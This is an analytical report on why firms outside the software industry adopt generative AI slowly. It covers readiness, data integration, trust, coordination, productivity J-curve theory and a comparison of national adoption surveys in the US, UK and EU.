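# Organisational barriers to adopting generative AI in firms outside the software industry

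## What adoption means in firms outside the software industry

Organisational barriers to generative AI are conditions inside a firm that prevent or limit its use of the technology, even when it can buy capable tools cheaply. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Most workplace tools of this kind, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, run on a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out several steps by itself, using other software. Agents can now fill in online forms, update customer records and draft summaries inside an email program, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model. Firms can buy such software by subscription, so the puzzle is less what the tools can do than why some firms make little use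 of them.

In this report, non-software firms are those whose main product is neither software nor an online service, such as manufacturers, builders, banks and shops. Studies of these firms do not always use the same word in the same sense. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 British businesses between February and May 2025. The glossary of the department's *AI Adoption Research* gives autonomous vehicles as an example of "agentic AI". Among firms using or planning to use AI, 12% of those in farming, mining, manufacturing and energy reported agentic AI, compared with 5% overall. That gap may be due more to machinery such as autonomous vehicles than to language models.

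### Four levels of adoption

Whether a firm "uses AI" depends on what one counts as use. The firm may have access, meaning that it has paid for a tool or allows one. Individual staff may use AI for their own tasks, or a business function such as marketing or finance may use it for the department's work. The most demanding level is workflow integration, where the firm builds AI into the regular steps, systems and responsibilities of a piece of work. For example, a model uses the order history to draft a reply to every supplier's query, and a named person approves the draft.

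Many workers start at the second of these levels rather than moving through them in order. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany between July and December 2024. They found that 64% used AI tools at work and about 20% used them frequently, but only around a third of users said that their employer had introduced the tool they relied on most. (The survey defined AI broadly, so some of this use is not generative.) Arntz and colleagues call the employee-led route informal. Employees can take it because consumer tools are available without going through the purchasing department. Informal use overlaps with shadow AI, the use of tools that an employer has not approved, but is broader because the employer may know about it and not mind. In the public-sector survey *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, published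 in November 2026, 65% of European respondents used generative AI, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI.

Conversely, a firm can officially adopt AI while few of its staff use it. In the businesses that told DSIT they used AI, an average of 30% of staff did so. More than half of these businesses said they used AI "constantly", but a firm could truthfully say this even if only one employee used it heavily.

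The US Census Bureau has begun to measure the levels separately. In November 2025 it added questions to its business survey that cover 15 business functions and, separately, training, changes to workflows and new technology investments (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, while workers used it for tasks in 23%. In some firms workers used AI although the firm reported no adoption, and in others the reverse was true. Among the adopters, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

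Small changes in a survey's wording can greatly affect the rate of AI use that manufacturers report. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services"; it then asked about use in "any of its business functions". The Federal Reserve economist Allen (2026) compared the two series in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The reported rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, among manufacturers and by 47% among professional services firms, such as law and accounting firms. Presumably many manufacturers had been using AI in the office and had reasonably left it out of their earlier answers. Other use is not counted under either wording, because workers may not know that their specialised software contains AI, as the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, points out (EIG, 2026).

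### A construction firm's question

A hypothetical construction firm with about a hundred staff builds schools and small offices. Its estimators, who price bids, want an assistant that answers questions about the costs of past projects, such as why the groundworks on the last school cost so much more than the tender (the firm's priced bid) had allowed. The tender is in a folder of spreadsheets and the invoices are in an accounts package. The reason, a flooded week and a late change to the drainage, is in the site manager's daily records, which are kept in a third supplier's product. Even if the firm bought every estimator a chatbot subscription, and most of them used it to draft letters while the marketing staff used it to write brochures, the firm would still be far from having that assistant. A real mid-sized construction business in the East Midlands described a similar problem to DSIT's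 interviewers in spring 2025. It said it had "too many various systems that don't all link together", and that AI would need data from all of them to get a true picture of the company.

### Four barriers inside the firm

Readiness is how far a firm has the skills, data, systems, money and commitment that a planned use of AI needs, so a firm can be ready for one use and not another. The construction firm is ready to use a language model to tidy up its letters, which takes a subscription and perhaps an afternoon. The cost assistant needs somebody who can choose a supplier and judge the answers, and a director willing to pay for months of preparation. When DSIT asked firms to rate themselves, 54% of those already using AI felt ready to use more of it, and 34% of those planning to start felt ready to do so. These ratings reflect confidence as well as resources, and the two groups probably had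 different projects in mind.

Data integration means making records held in separate systems findable, consistent and accessible to a tool under the right permissions. A school project, for example, may appear as a job number in the accounts and a street name in the site records, and until someone matches the two, nobody can compare what the firm paid with what happened on site. Permissions are a separate problem because the accounts package also holds salaries. Assistants that work with a firm's records usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the firm's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, so the answer depends on the search reaching the right records. Data integration overlaps with readiness, but it deserves its own name because a firm can keep excellent records and still have no way of bringing them together.

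User trust is a barrier to adoption when it does not match the tool's reliability. Trust is calibrated when users rely on a tool's output as much as its reliability on the task warrants. An estimator who ignores sound answers gets no benefit from an AI assistant, and one who copies a wrong figure into a bid may commit the firm to building at a loss. DSIT's interviewers found both caution and a lack of it. One large business in the farming, mining, manufacturing and energy group said that its use of ChatGPT required no oversight. A transport business had tried AI cameras on its trucks, found them unreliable and stopped the rollout. The cameras were not generative AI, but the case illustrates calibrated trust, since the firm had good reason to distrust them and the barrier was the product itself.

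Coordination concerns changes that bring benefits only if several people or departments make them together. The assistant helps the estimators if the site managers write down why costs moved and the accounts staff book each invoice to the right job. Both groups would be doing extra work for the estimators' benefit, so neither has much reason to start alone. At TV 2, a large Nordic media company, generative AI arrived while the company was reorganising around agile working, in which teams plan and deliver in short cycles. The case study *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026) found that the technology became entangled in existing tensions over autonomy, alignment, learning and coordination, and concluded that the challenge was organisational rather than technological. However, TV 2 is a single, software-intensive company, and it has worries about editorial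 credibility that a builder would not share.

Having no worthwhile use for AI is different from facing one of these barriers. A firm that investigates AI and finds nothing worth doing with it has made a sound decision, and training would not change that. DSIT therefore listed "we have not identified a use" separately from skills, data complexity, cost and regulation, and it was the most common answer. But the answer is ambiguous. A mid-sized retailer found it hard to picture what AI would do in a shop, and may have been right. A respondent at a large retailer in Wales, who believed they knew more about AI than anyone else in the business, said they did not know what solutions were available. A firm in that position cannot tell whether it has a use for AI, so its problem is one of readiness.

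Some barriers to adoption, such as the law and suppliers' prices, come from outside the firm. An architecture practice asked DSIT's interviewers who would be liable if an AI tool put a mistake into a building design, which a firm cannot settle by reorganising. The supplier also sets the subscription fee. Other costs arise inside the firm, such as the cost of sorting out ten years of badly labelled records, so a manager who tells a survey that "the cost is too high" could mean either kind.

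### How non-software firms are supposed to differ

People who expect builders or factories to find generative AI harder to adopt than software companies do usually assume that these firms have few technical staff, older systems, records scattered across many suppliers' products, physical or regulated work, and output that no one can test automatically. These are sensible starting assumptions, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

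The shortage of technical staff shows in how firms acquire AI. In DSIT's survey, 71% of the businesses that used text tools had bought them ready-made, and many interviewees said they lacked the expertise to build their own. However, that figure includes technology companies, and buying ready-made tools is often sensible anyway. Survey answers alone cannot show whether missing skills hold firms back or are just a reason that comes easily to mind when an interviewer asks.

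Reliance on older systems distinguishes firms outside the software industry from software companies less than it seems to. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reviews studies of industry at large alongside studies of software development, and its combined list of obstacles includes legacy and proprietary systems, confidentiality, governance and the need for human oversight. Software developers evidently struggle with old code and closed products too. It is also an assumption that scattered records are a bigger obstacle for a builder than for a software company, despite the East Midlands firm's vivid complaint, and only comparisons between sectors can test it.

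There is better evidence that AI reaches the physical side of a business last. Bonney and colleagues found that production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it, and that manufacturing, retail and wholesale were behind the knowledge-intensive sectors. Barriers to adoption could explain this pattern, but it could be explained equally well by language models being less useful for physical work. Regulation further complicates the explanation based on barriers, because banks are heavily regulated, yet Allen found finance among the sectors with the highest use at the end of 2025. Banks also employ many programmers, so "non-software" covers firms with very different resources.

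Of the five differences, the one in testing has the best evidence, at least as a fact about the technology. A programmer can run automatic checks on model-written code and know within minutes whether it passes, whereas a contractor learns whether a tender price was right when the building is finished. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that the speed-up it measured may not extend to tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models for the nonprofit METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement than on coding, and that when METR had them design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs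 useful.

Outside the software industry, people do the checking. In DSIT's survey, 84% of the firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking. In the interviews, this was mostly left to whoever had used the tool, and only a few firms had a set procedure. These findings do not show that checking takes as much time as AI saves, but experiments can test whether it does.

### What each kind of evidence can show

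Theory offers reasons why a useful tool might spread slowly. One is the need for complementary investment, which is spending on training, data or process redesign that makes the technology more valuable. Theory cannot establish how much each reason matters in a given year. Experiments typically give a tool to some workers at random and withhold it from others, so researchers can attribute differences in results to the tool. However, this evidence mostly covers tasks the researchers chose, over days or months, in firms that agreed to take part.

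Surveys provide the broadest evidence, but their headline figures can seem contradictory because they differ in who answered and how firms are weighted. Allen compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, and 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI. The first figure is firm-weighted, which means it counts every firm equally, and most American firms are tiny. The last comes from executives and is employment-weighted, which means it counts each firm by its number of workers. Allen treats it as an upper bound on access, since people at a firm that has adopted AI may not have access to it themselves.

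Surveys agree more on where AI use is high than on how high it is. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared what European workers reported in 2024 with what enterprises reported, across 303 combinations of country and industry, and found a correlation of 0.86. Non-response is a weakness throughout. Around 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau approached answered its extra questions, according to Bonney and colleagues, and DSIT's response rate was 9%. DSIT also spoke to the person in charge of technology, who may not know about unsanctioned use.

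Usage records avoid the problem of faulty memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted messages and active users in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organisations, up to March 2026. It included weeks when a customer had an open workspace that nobody used. OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers, and the records leave out personal accounts and rival products. They can show how much a firm's staff used this one tool, but not why another firm never bought it. Interviews and case studies are needed to find the reasons and the order in which problems arose, but they can't show how common those problems are.

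All of this evidence lags behind the technology. DSIT's fieldwork ended sixteen months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so a complaint from that spring about inaccurate answers may be about software that nobody would now choose. The complaint that a firm's systems do not link together is probably less out of date, because a better model does not by itself match the job numbers in the accounts to the street names in the site records.

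## Why theory predicts that useful tools spread slowly through firms

Much of the theory of slow adoption starts from the idea that some investments are complementary, which economists define as each raising the return on the other. The construction firm, for example, could spend months matching job numbers to street names, but would gain little more than a tidier archive unless its estimators also got an assistant that could search it. The assistant, in turn, needs an orderly archive to be valuable.

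Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, used detailed data on American firms to look for complementarity among information technology, the reorganisation of work, and new products and services. If these changes are complementary, firms should tend to make them together and should gain more from the combination than from each change alone. They found evidence of both, and firms making the changes also tended to employ more skilled workers. Because the data are observational, good management may explain part of the pattern. A well-run firm might make all three changes and would have done well anyway.

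### Two investments that lose money separately

Suppose the firm can buy the assistant, clean up its records, or do both. The figures are invented and could be in tens of thousands of pounds.

| What the firm pays for | Yield | Cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant only | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Clean records only | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | +2 |

Estimating and accounts have separate budgets. The head of estimating expects to lose 2 on the assistant and declines. The head of accounts expects to lose 3 on the records and also declines. Neither has made a mistake, but the firm misses a gain of 2.

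Each department would have more reason to invest if it could count on the other to do the same. Once the records are clean, the assistant adds 9 for a cost of 4, and once the assistant is there, cleaning the records adds 8 for a cost of 4. But the departments would still have to agree on how to divide the total yield of 10. If it all goes to the estimators, the accounts staff spend 4 and get nothing back. Both would be better off if the estimators paid the accounts staff between 4 and 6, but few firms have a way to make such payments, so the decision usually falls to a director who controls both budgets.

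If the combination might fail and leave only the separate yields of 2 and 1, that director needs at least a five in seven chance of success, or about 71%, for the project to break even.

In the same example, if the cost of the assistant falls from 4 to 0.5, the estimators can buy it without asking anybody and gain 1.5, and the firm then counts as an adopter. The firm would gain 5.5 if it paid for the records as well, but the accounts department would still have to spend 4 on records that are worth only 1 to it. Falling prices can therefore make use widespread but narrow, much as in the United States, where most adopters use AI in three business functions or fewer. An experiment that gives workers an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot and changes nothing else can measure only the yield of 2.

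Large firms use AI more than small firms, according to the Census Bureau's figures, although agreement should be easier in a small firm, where a single owner often controls every budget. Scale presumably outweighs this advantage, because cleaning the records costs about the same whether a builder prices ten jobs a year or a hundred, and the larger builder uses them more often.

The theory of complementary investment would be hard to defend if firms that bought the tool without changing their records and routines did about as well as comparable firms that bought it and changed both.

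### The productivity J-curve

If the director pays for both, the firm's productivity will probably look worse before it looks better, partly because of how statisticians measure it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) sets out this argument in a working paper, and the version published in 2021 applies it to American data on computer hardware and software.

The argument starts from growth accounting, which splits output growth into parts. One part comes from using more capital, such as machines and buildings, and another from using more labour, each weighted by its share of income. The growth that these extra inputs can't explain is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, any mistake in counting inputs or outputs ends up in it.

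Suppose the construction firm's hundred workers produce 100 units of building work a year. In the first year of the project, ten of them match records and retrain their colleagues. Output falls to 90 while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The firm has also produced an orderly archive and a trained staff, but neither appears in its measured output. In the second year all hundred workers build again, and with the archive's help they produce 103 units. Measured productivity rises by 14% from the year before and is 3% above its starting level. Some of that 3% is a return on the archive, which nobody counted as capital, so the improvement now looks larger than it is.

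Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J. For one type of capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express it as follows:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

z is the price of a unit of visible investment, such as software, and λ is its value once the firm has installed it and made everything around it work. The first bracket is the hidden investment that goes with each pound of visible investment, including the cost of disruption. The second is visible investment as a share of output. The third is the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock. If every £1 of software needs £2 of hidden work, software investment is 2% of output, and that investment grows by 20% a year while the stock grows by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points a year. When investment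 grows more slowly than the stock, official figures overstate productivity growth. When both grow at the same rate, the error in the growth figures disappears, even if the hidden work continues.

Nobody records λ, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than the cost of its visible assets, they attribute the excess to hidden assets. In their regressions, each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with about $1.90 to $3.00 of market value, depending on what else they controlled for. After adjusting for the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official measure. They estimated that the effect of AI was small but growing.

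Share prices also reflect investors' hopes, so this method overstates capital if investors are too optimistic about AI. The method also doesn't work for a privately owned builder, which has no share price.

### A test on American manufacturers

In the bookkeeping version of the J-curve, the firm's apparent loss is an investment. But a firm may also lose output because the new arrangement works badly at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested for both kinds of loss in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*.

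McElheran and colleagues used two sets of Census Bureau data. One covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants, whose managers answered a compulsory survey about 2021. The response rate was 68%, far above that of the voluntary surveys of AI use. The questions covered AI in functions such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, as well as specific technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used any AI. The other set follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and then tracks their growth to 2021. The researchers combined the answers into an index and reported what was associated with a rise of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much plants differ.

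They estimated the short-run loss in three ways:

- Among plants in 2021, one standard deviation more AI went with TFP 1.33% lower, after allowing for size, industry, management practices, other digital technology and much else. The loss is clear only after they also allow for the plant's capital stock; without that step the estimate is close to zero.
- Comparing each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of about 2%. This removes lasting differences between firms, such as good management.
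- The third estimate is 44%. It rests on an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how much AI a plant uses but should not otherwise affect its productivity. They chose whether the manager had left out lack of AI expertise when listing obstacles to AI.

The 44% is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm should expect. McElheran and colleagues attribute it to about 3% of plants, which were on the margin of adopting and much less likely than average to be highly digitalised. The same method puts the loss of profit at about $11 million, as much as the average plant's entire profit. There is also reason to doubt the instrument, because only 12% of managers named lack of expertise as an obstacle, and many of the other 88% may never have looked into AI closely enough to notice what they lacked. In the instrument's favour, McElheran and colleagues found no sign of a separate effect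 on productivity in two groups of plants where expertise did not lead to more AI use. The two smaller estimates agree with each other and are more believable as averages.

Other changes suggest that some of the disruption was real. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. These results depend on the same instrument, so their direction is more informative than their size.

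### Which firms recovered

Firms that used more AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 grew faster over those four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth, 0.5% more revenue growth and 0.3% more labour productivity growth, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5%. The productivity gain is small beside the earlier 2% loss. The two measures differ, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they do not show that the average adopter had made up its loss by 2021. McElheran and colleagues say they could not locate the point at which returns turn positive. Leaving out the firms that disappeared also probably makes the recovery look better than it was.

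The coefficients for 2012 to 2017 imply that AI use was associated with higher productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity in older ones. The average firm in the data was 25 years old. Firms trying to enter new markets or launch new products had smaller productivity losses, but firms competing on low cost did not.

Older plants lost more partly because they abandoned practices that had worked. When plants over 25 years old used more AI, they did less to review performance figures with shop-floor staff, and fewer of their workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the old plants' loss to such changes, again using the doubtful instrument. They also estimate that plants gained when other plants in the same firm used AI. If so, the plant that suffers the disruption gets only part of the return, like the accounts department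 in the example above.

The manufacturing data cover industrial AI before generative tools arrived in late 2022. A factory that installs machine vision may have to train it on its own products and rearrange the line around it, whereas an estimator can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. The dip should therefore be much shallower, or absent, when individuals use generative AI for their own tasks. A firm that rebuilds its bidding process around an assistant is more like the factory, but the size of its losses cannot be predicted from the manufacturing data.

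### What would count against the J-curve

Supporters of AI can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing result. If executives report that AI has had no effect on productivity, supporters can reply that the firms are still investing. If the same executives report no effect five years later, supporters can reply that the dip is a long one. They can also cite history. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to raise American productivity figures, and that a slump accompanied the first 25 years of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. But these examples were chosen from technologies that eventually succeeded, and a technology that never raised productivity would have produced the same early figures.

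EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* tested whether productivity accelerated more in American sectors where more firms had adopted AI by 2025, and found mixed results. These results fit either a J-curve or AI having had little effect so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that AI falling short of expectations could also explain slow productivity growth.

More elaborate theories can have the same problem. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI's benefits depend on how well a firm's hierarchy and incentives suit it. They give each a score between 0 and 1 and multiply the two, so a firm with 0.5 on both gets a quarter of the potential benefit from its AI expertise. Multiplying makes sense because good incentives can't make up for a hierarchy that keeps the specialists away from the people doing the work. But unless researchers measure the scores beforehand,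 they can choose them afterwards to fit any shortfall.

The best reply is that the J-curve explanation can be checked. The dip is supposed to come from work on processes, training and data, and a firm can record the hours it spends on that work. A firm that bought subscriptions, changed nothing else and saw no benefit is not in the dip, because it has made no hidden investment that could bring benefits later.

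The theory would fail if, after a period fixed in advance, firms that recorded a lot of this work were still no more productive than similar firms that had waited. The comparison would have to include firms that closed or gave up on AI. It would also count against the theory if the size of a firm's hidden investment were unrelated to how far its productivity first fell and then rose. McElheran and colleagues found a broad pattern of early losses and later growth, which supports the theory, but they did not observe when each firm adopted AI or how many hours it spent on this work.

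### Theories of readiness

The J-curve explains why returns come late, but it is less useful for predicting which firms will start adopting a tool. Management researchers have studied that question by looking at conditions within firms before adoption.

The broadest scheme is the technology-organisation-environment framework, which Tornatzky and Fleischer introduced in 1990. It groups the influences on adoption into the technologies available to a firm, the firm's size, structure and resources, and its surroundings, such as competitors and regulators. It predicts that the same tool will spread unevenly because firms differ in all of these. Weinberg (2025), in *A Framework for the Adoption and Integration of Generative AI*, argues that it is not specific enough for generative AI. He argues that mid-sized firms tend to lack money and specialists while large ones struggle to coordinate their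 units, a difference that a single scale of size doesn't capture. His four-phase alternative has not yet been tested.

Almost anything that affects adoption fits under one of the three headings, so no observation could refute the framework as a whole. It becomes testable when someone names a specific factor. For example, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that plants with cloud computing and predictive analytics used more AI, whereas older on-site computer equipment made no such difference. That result contradicts the claim that IT spending of any kind makes a factory ready for AI.

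Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this depends mainly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A construction firm that has spent years analysing its costs can judge a supplier's demonstration and see where the AI assistant would go wrong, and each project makes the next one easier to assess. The theory predicts that experienced firms will pull ahead and that firms which start late may stay behind. The link between predictive analytics and AI fits this prediction.

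The theory of absorptive capacity fits generative AI imperfectly. An employee can use a chatbot with little related knowledge, and in Germany many did so before their employers had introduced anything. Absorptive capacity probably matters more for integrating AI into workflows than for individual use. If firms with no experience of data analysis integrated it as quickly as experienced firms of similar size, the theory would explain little about its adoption.

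Weiner (2009) shifted attention from a firm's resources to its members' beliefs. In his theory, an organisation is ready for a change when its members share a commitment to carrying it out and the confidence that together they can. He predicts that they will then start sooner, try harder and keep going when problems appear. The construction firm might have the money and the software but still be unready because its site managers think that writing down why costs changed is pointless, or doubt that the accounts staff will do their part. Researchers could test the theory by asking staff about their commitment and confidence before a project begins. If the answers did not predict which projects succeeded among firms with similar resources, Weiner would be wrong about the importance of these beliefs.

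For *Ready or Not, AI Comes*, Jöhnk, Weißert and Wyrtki (2021) interviewed 25 experts about firms' readiness for AI and sorted the factors that emerged into strategic alignment, resources, knowledge, culture and data. They treated readiness as dependent on the particular use. Their account implies that firms strong on these factors will adopt AI more successfully, but the interviews show only what experts believe matters. Testing the prediction would require scoring firms before adoption and checking whether the low scorers did worse. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and a ready-made assistant may need less technical knowledge than the systems those experts had in mind.

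### Becoming ready by using the tool

Any readiness checklist may mistake the results of using AI for conditions a firm must meet before it starts. Staff learn by using the tool, a failed search shows which records need attention, and managers grow keen after an early success. A consultant who finds trained staff, orderly data and enthusiastic managers at firms that already use AI well may conclude that firms need these things first. If they usually develop after a firm starts, a firm that follows the checklist will delay the work that would produce them.

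The evidence fits both accounts, readiness and learning by using. In the DSIT survey, firms already using AI were more likely to feel ready for more of it than firms planning to start, but that readiness could be a cause of their use or a result of it. Chatterji and colleagues found that American public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were spending more than others on research and on selling and administration, which they take as a sign of earlier investment in the firm's capabilities. This favours the readiness account. They also found that usage, measured by the amount of text generated, grew roughly fourfold between June 2025 and March 2026 among organisations that already had the product. That looks more like learning by using, though better models could also have contributed to the growth.

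McElheran and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking at plants' productivity before the plants reported using AI. Higher productivity did not predict more AI use, which they read as a sign that organisational readiness is a key barrier. The finding counts against the idea that better factories are more likely to adopt AI. It is weaker evidence that readiness matters, because managers most often named cost and the lack of a use for AI as obstacles. A productive factory with no use for AI would look the same in the data as one that was not ready for it.

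Defenders of the readiness theories can reasonably answer the charge of circularity. Absorptive capacity theory has always held that capacity grows with experience, which includes learning by using. One use of a tool can also build up a condition that another use requires. Drafting letters with a chatbot, for example, teaches the estimators what a language model gets wrong, although it does nothing for the job numbers. To test the theories better, researchers would have to score firms' readiness for a named use before they begin, then follow both the high and the low scorers, including those that give up. If the low scorers caught up within a few months by using the tool, their earlier lack of readiness would not have been a major barrier.

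Readiness can also fall after a firm adopts AI. In the manufacturing data, plants that closely monitored production and set clear targets were more likely to use AI, but the older plants that used more AI then dropped some of those practices. A firm that assesses its readiness only once, before the purchase, would not detect this decline.

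## What national surveys find about use and reasons for not using AI

Theory predicts that AI will spread slowly and unevenly. Surveys measure how many firms use it and record the reasons others give for not using it. Four surveys cover whole economies. The US Census Bureau questions American businesses every two weeks, DSIT commissioned a single British survey in 2025, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes yearly figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports executives' answers to the same questions in four countries. All four surveys count every kind of AI, including older ones such as machine learning, and their headline rates of use range from 16% to 69%.

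| Where | When | Firms covered | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly all private employers outside farming | 18% |
| United Kingdom | February to May 2025 | Private firms with 5 or more employees, except in health and education | 16% |
| European Union | 2025 | Firms with 10 or more workers, except in finance, farming and mining | 20% |
| US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms whose executives belong to standing survey panels | 69% |

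### What each survey found

The American survey is by far the largest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that the Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses a year, splits them into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks. Answering is voluntary, and the Bureau gives extra weight to the kinds of firm that answered least, by state, sector and size. This weighting can't correct for differences in firms' interest in AI. If firms that use AI are more willing to fill in online forms, the published rate of AI use will be too high. The risk is probably smaller than in a survey that advertises AI as its subject, because most of the regular questions are about topics such as demand and hiring.

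Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Bureau added its longer set of AI questions, which about 117,000 businesses answered. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and these firms employed 32% of the workforce. Of these adopters, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT.

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports why some businesses don't use AI in a state whose figures closely track the national ones. Businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months most often said it was "not applicable" to them. Not knowing what AI could do came second, ahead of cost. Most businesses that used AI had not changed their operations to accommodate it in the previous six months. The few that made changes mostly developed new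 workflows or trained their staff. Most American users are therefore unlikely to be in the dip of the J-curve.

Use has risen since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a national rate of 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The first part of this rise was close to what firms had predicted. Around the turn of the year, 21.6% expected to be using AI within six months, and in July 2026 the rate was between 21.5% and 21.8%.

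In Britain, 16% of the firms in DSIT's survey used AI in early 2025, another 5% planned to, and 80% neither used it nor planned to (figures are rounded). Of all firms, 51% did not see AI as relevant to them. When asked what prevented adoption, or had prevented it in the past, 71% said they had not identified a use for AI and 60% said they had limited skills or knowledge. Only 21% named data complexity, which in the questionnaire covered both a lack of data and unstructured data.

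The main source for the EU is Eurostat's 2025 database, which supplied the figures in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI). Across the EU, 19.95% of firms used AI, compared with only 5.21% in Romania and 8.36% in Poland. Part of the increase since 2024 comes from a change of definition, since Eurostat now counts eight technologies instead of seven.

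In 2026, 37% of German firms with 10 or more workers used AI, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026). Of those, 59% used it to create images, video or audio, and 35% used it to generate text or program code. This means about 13% of all German firms of this size reported using AI to generate text or code.

Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives has the highest rate of AI use. It used existing panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, 69% of nearly 6,000 firms used some form of AI, including 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The most common use was text generation with language models, at 41% of firms.

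Despite this wide use, 89% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the past three years. Yotzov and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.29% over that period by counting a small effect as 2.5%, a large one as 7.5% and no effect as zero. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

DSIT's results look far more favourable, with 56% of British firms that used AI reporting that their employees had become more productive. Much of the difference arises because DSIT put the question only to users, which made up 16% of firms, so the 56% amounts to about 9% of all firms. In the British part of the executives' survey, a similar 11% of firms reported some effect on productivity. The results for users alone still differ. If only users reported effects, at most about one in six British users in the executives' survey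 did so, compared with 56% in DSIT's. Presumably the executives' survey includes many light users that DSIT's survey would have missed. Neither survey measured productivity independently, and many of the firms DSIT interviewed had no formal way of tracing a change in productivity or revenue to AI.

### Why the rates run from 16% to 69%

Timing explains little of the 45-point gap between the two UK surveys. The Bank of England's panel reported a rate of 61% between February and April 2025, almost the same months in which DSIT reported 16%. Survey dates still matter somewhat, since the panel's rate rose to 71% by the following winter.

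How a survey weights firms matters more. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 90 have 5 workers each and 10 have 200 each. If 9 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 14% when every firm counts equally and about 43% when firms are weighted by employment.

| | Firms | Firms using AI | Workers | Workers at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 90 | 9 | 450 | 45 |
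| Large firms | 10 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All firms | 100 | 14 | 2,450 | 1,045 |

For the same economy, the firm-weighted rate is 14% and the employment-weighted rate is 43% (1,045 of 2,450 workers). Neither rate measures the share of workers who use AI. If 30% of the staff at each adopting firm used it, the average among DSIT's adopters, that share would be about 13%. An unweighted survey of equal numbers of small and large firms would produce a rate of 30%.

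American surveys can sample very different mixes of firms. Allen reports that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 workers. Such firms made up 90% of the Census Bureau's respondents but only 38% of the Atlanta Fed's panel. Firms with 250 or more workers are 0.9% of all US firms but 27% of that panel. Yotzov and colleagues present the American figure of 78% as a share of firms, but Allen describes it as employment-weighted. Allen considers differences in sampling and in the unit counted the most important reason the American estimates disagree.

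The Bureau's own employment-weighted rate suggests that weighting explains only part of the gap. That rate was 32% for almost the same months, 46 points below the other employment-weighted American figure. Weighting by workers would not bring DSIT's rate up to the British panel's either, since only 36% of even the large firms in DSIT's survey used AI.

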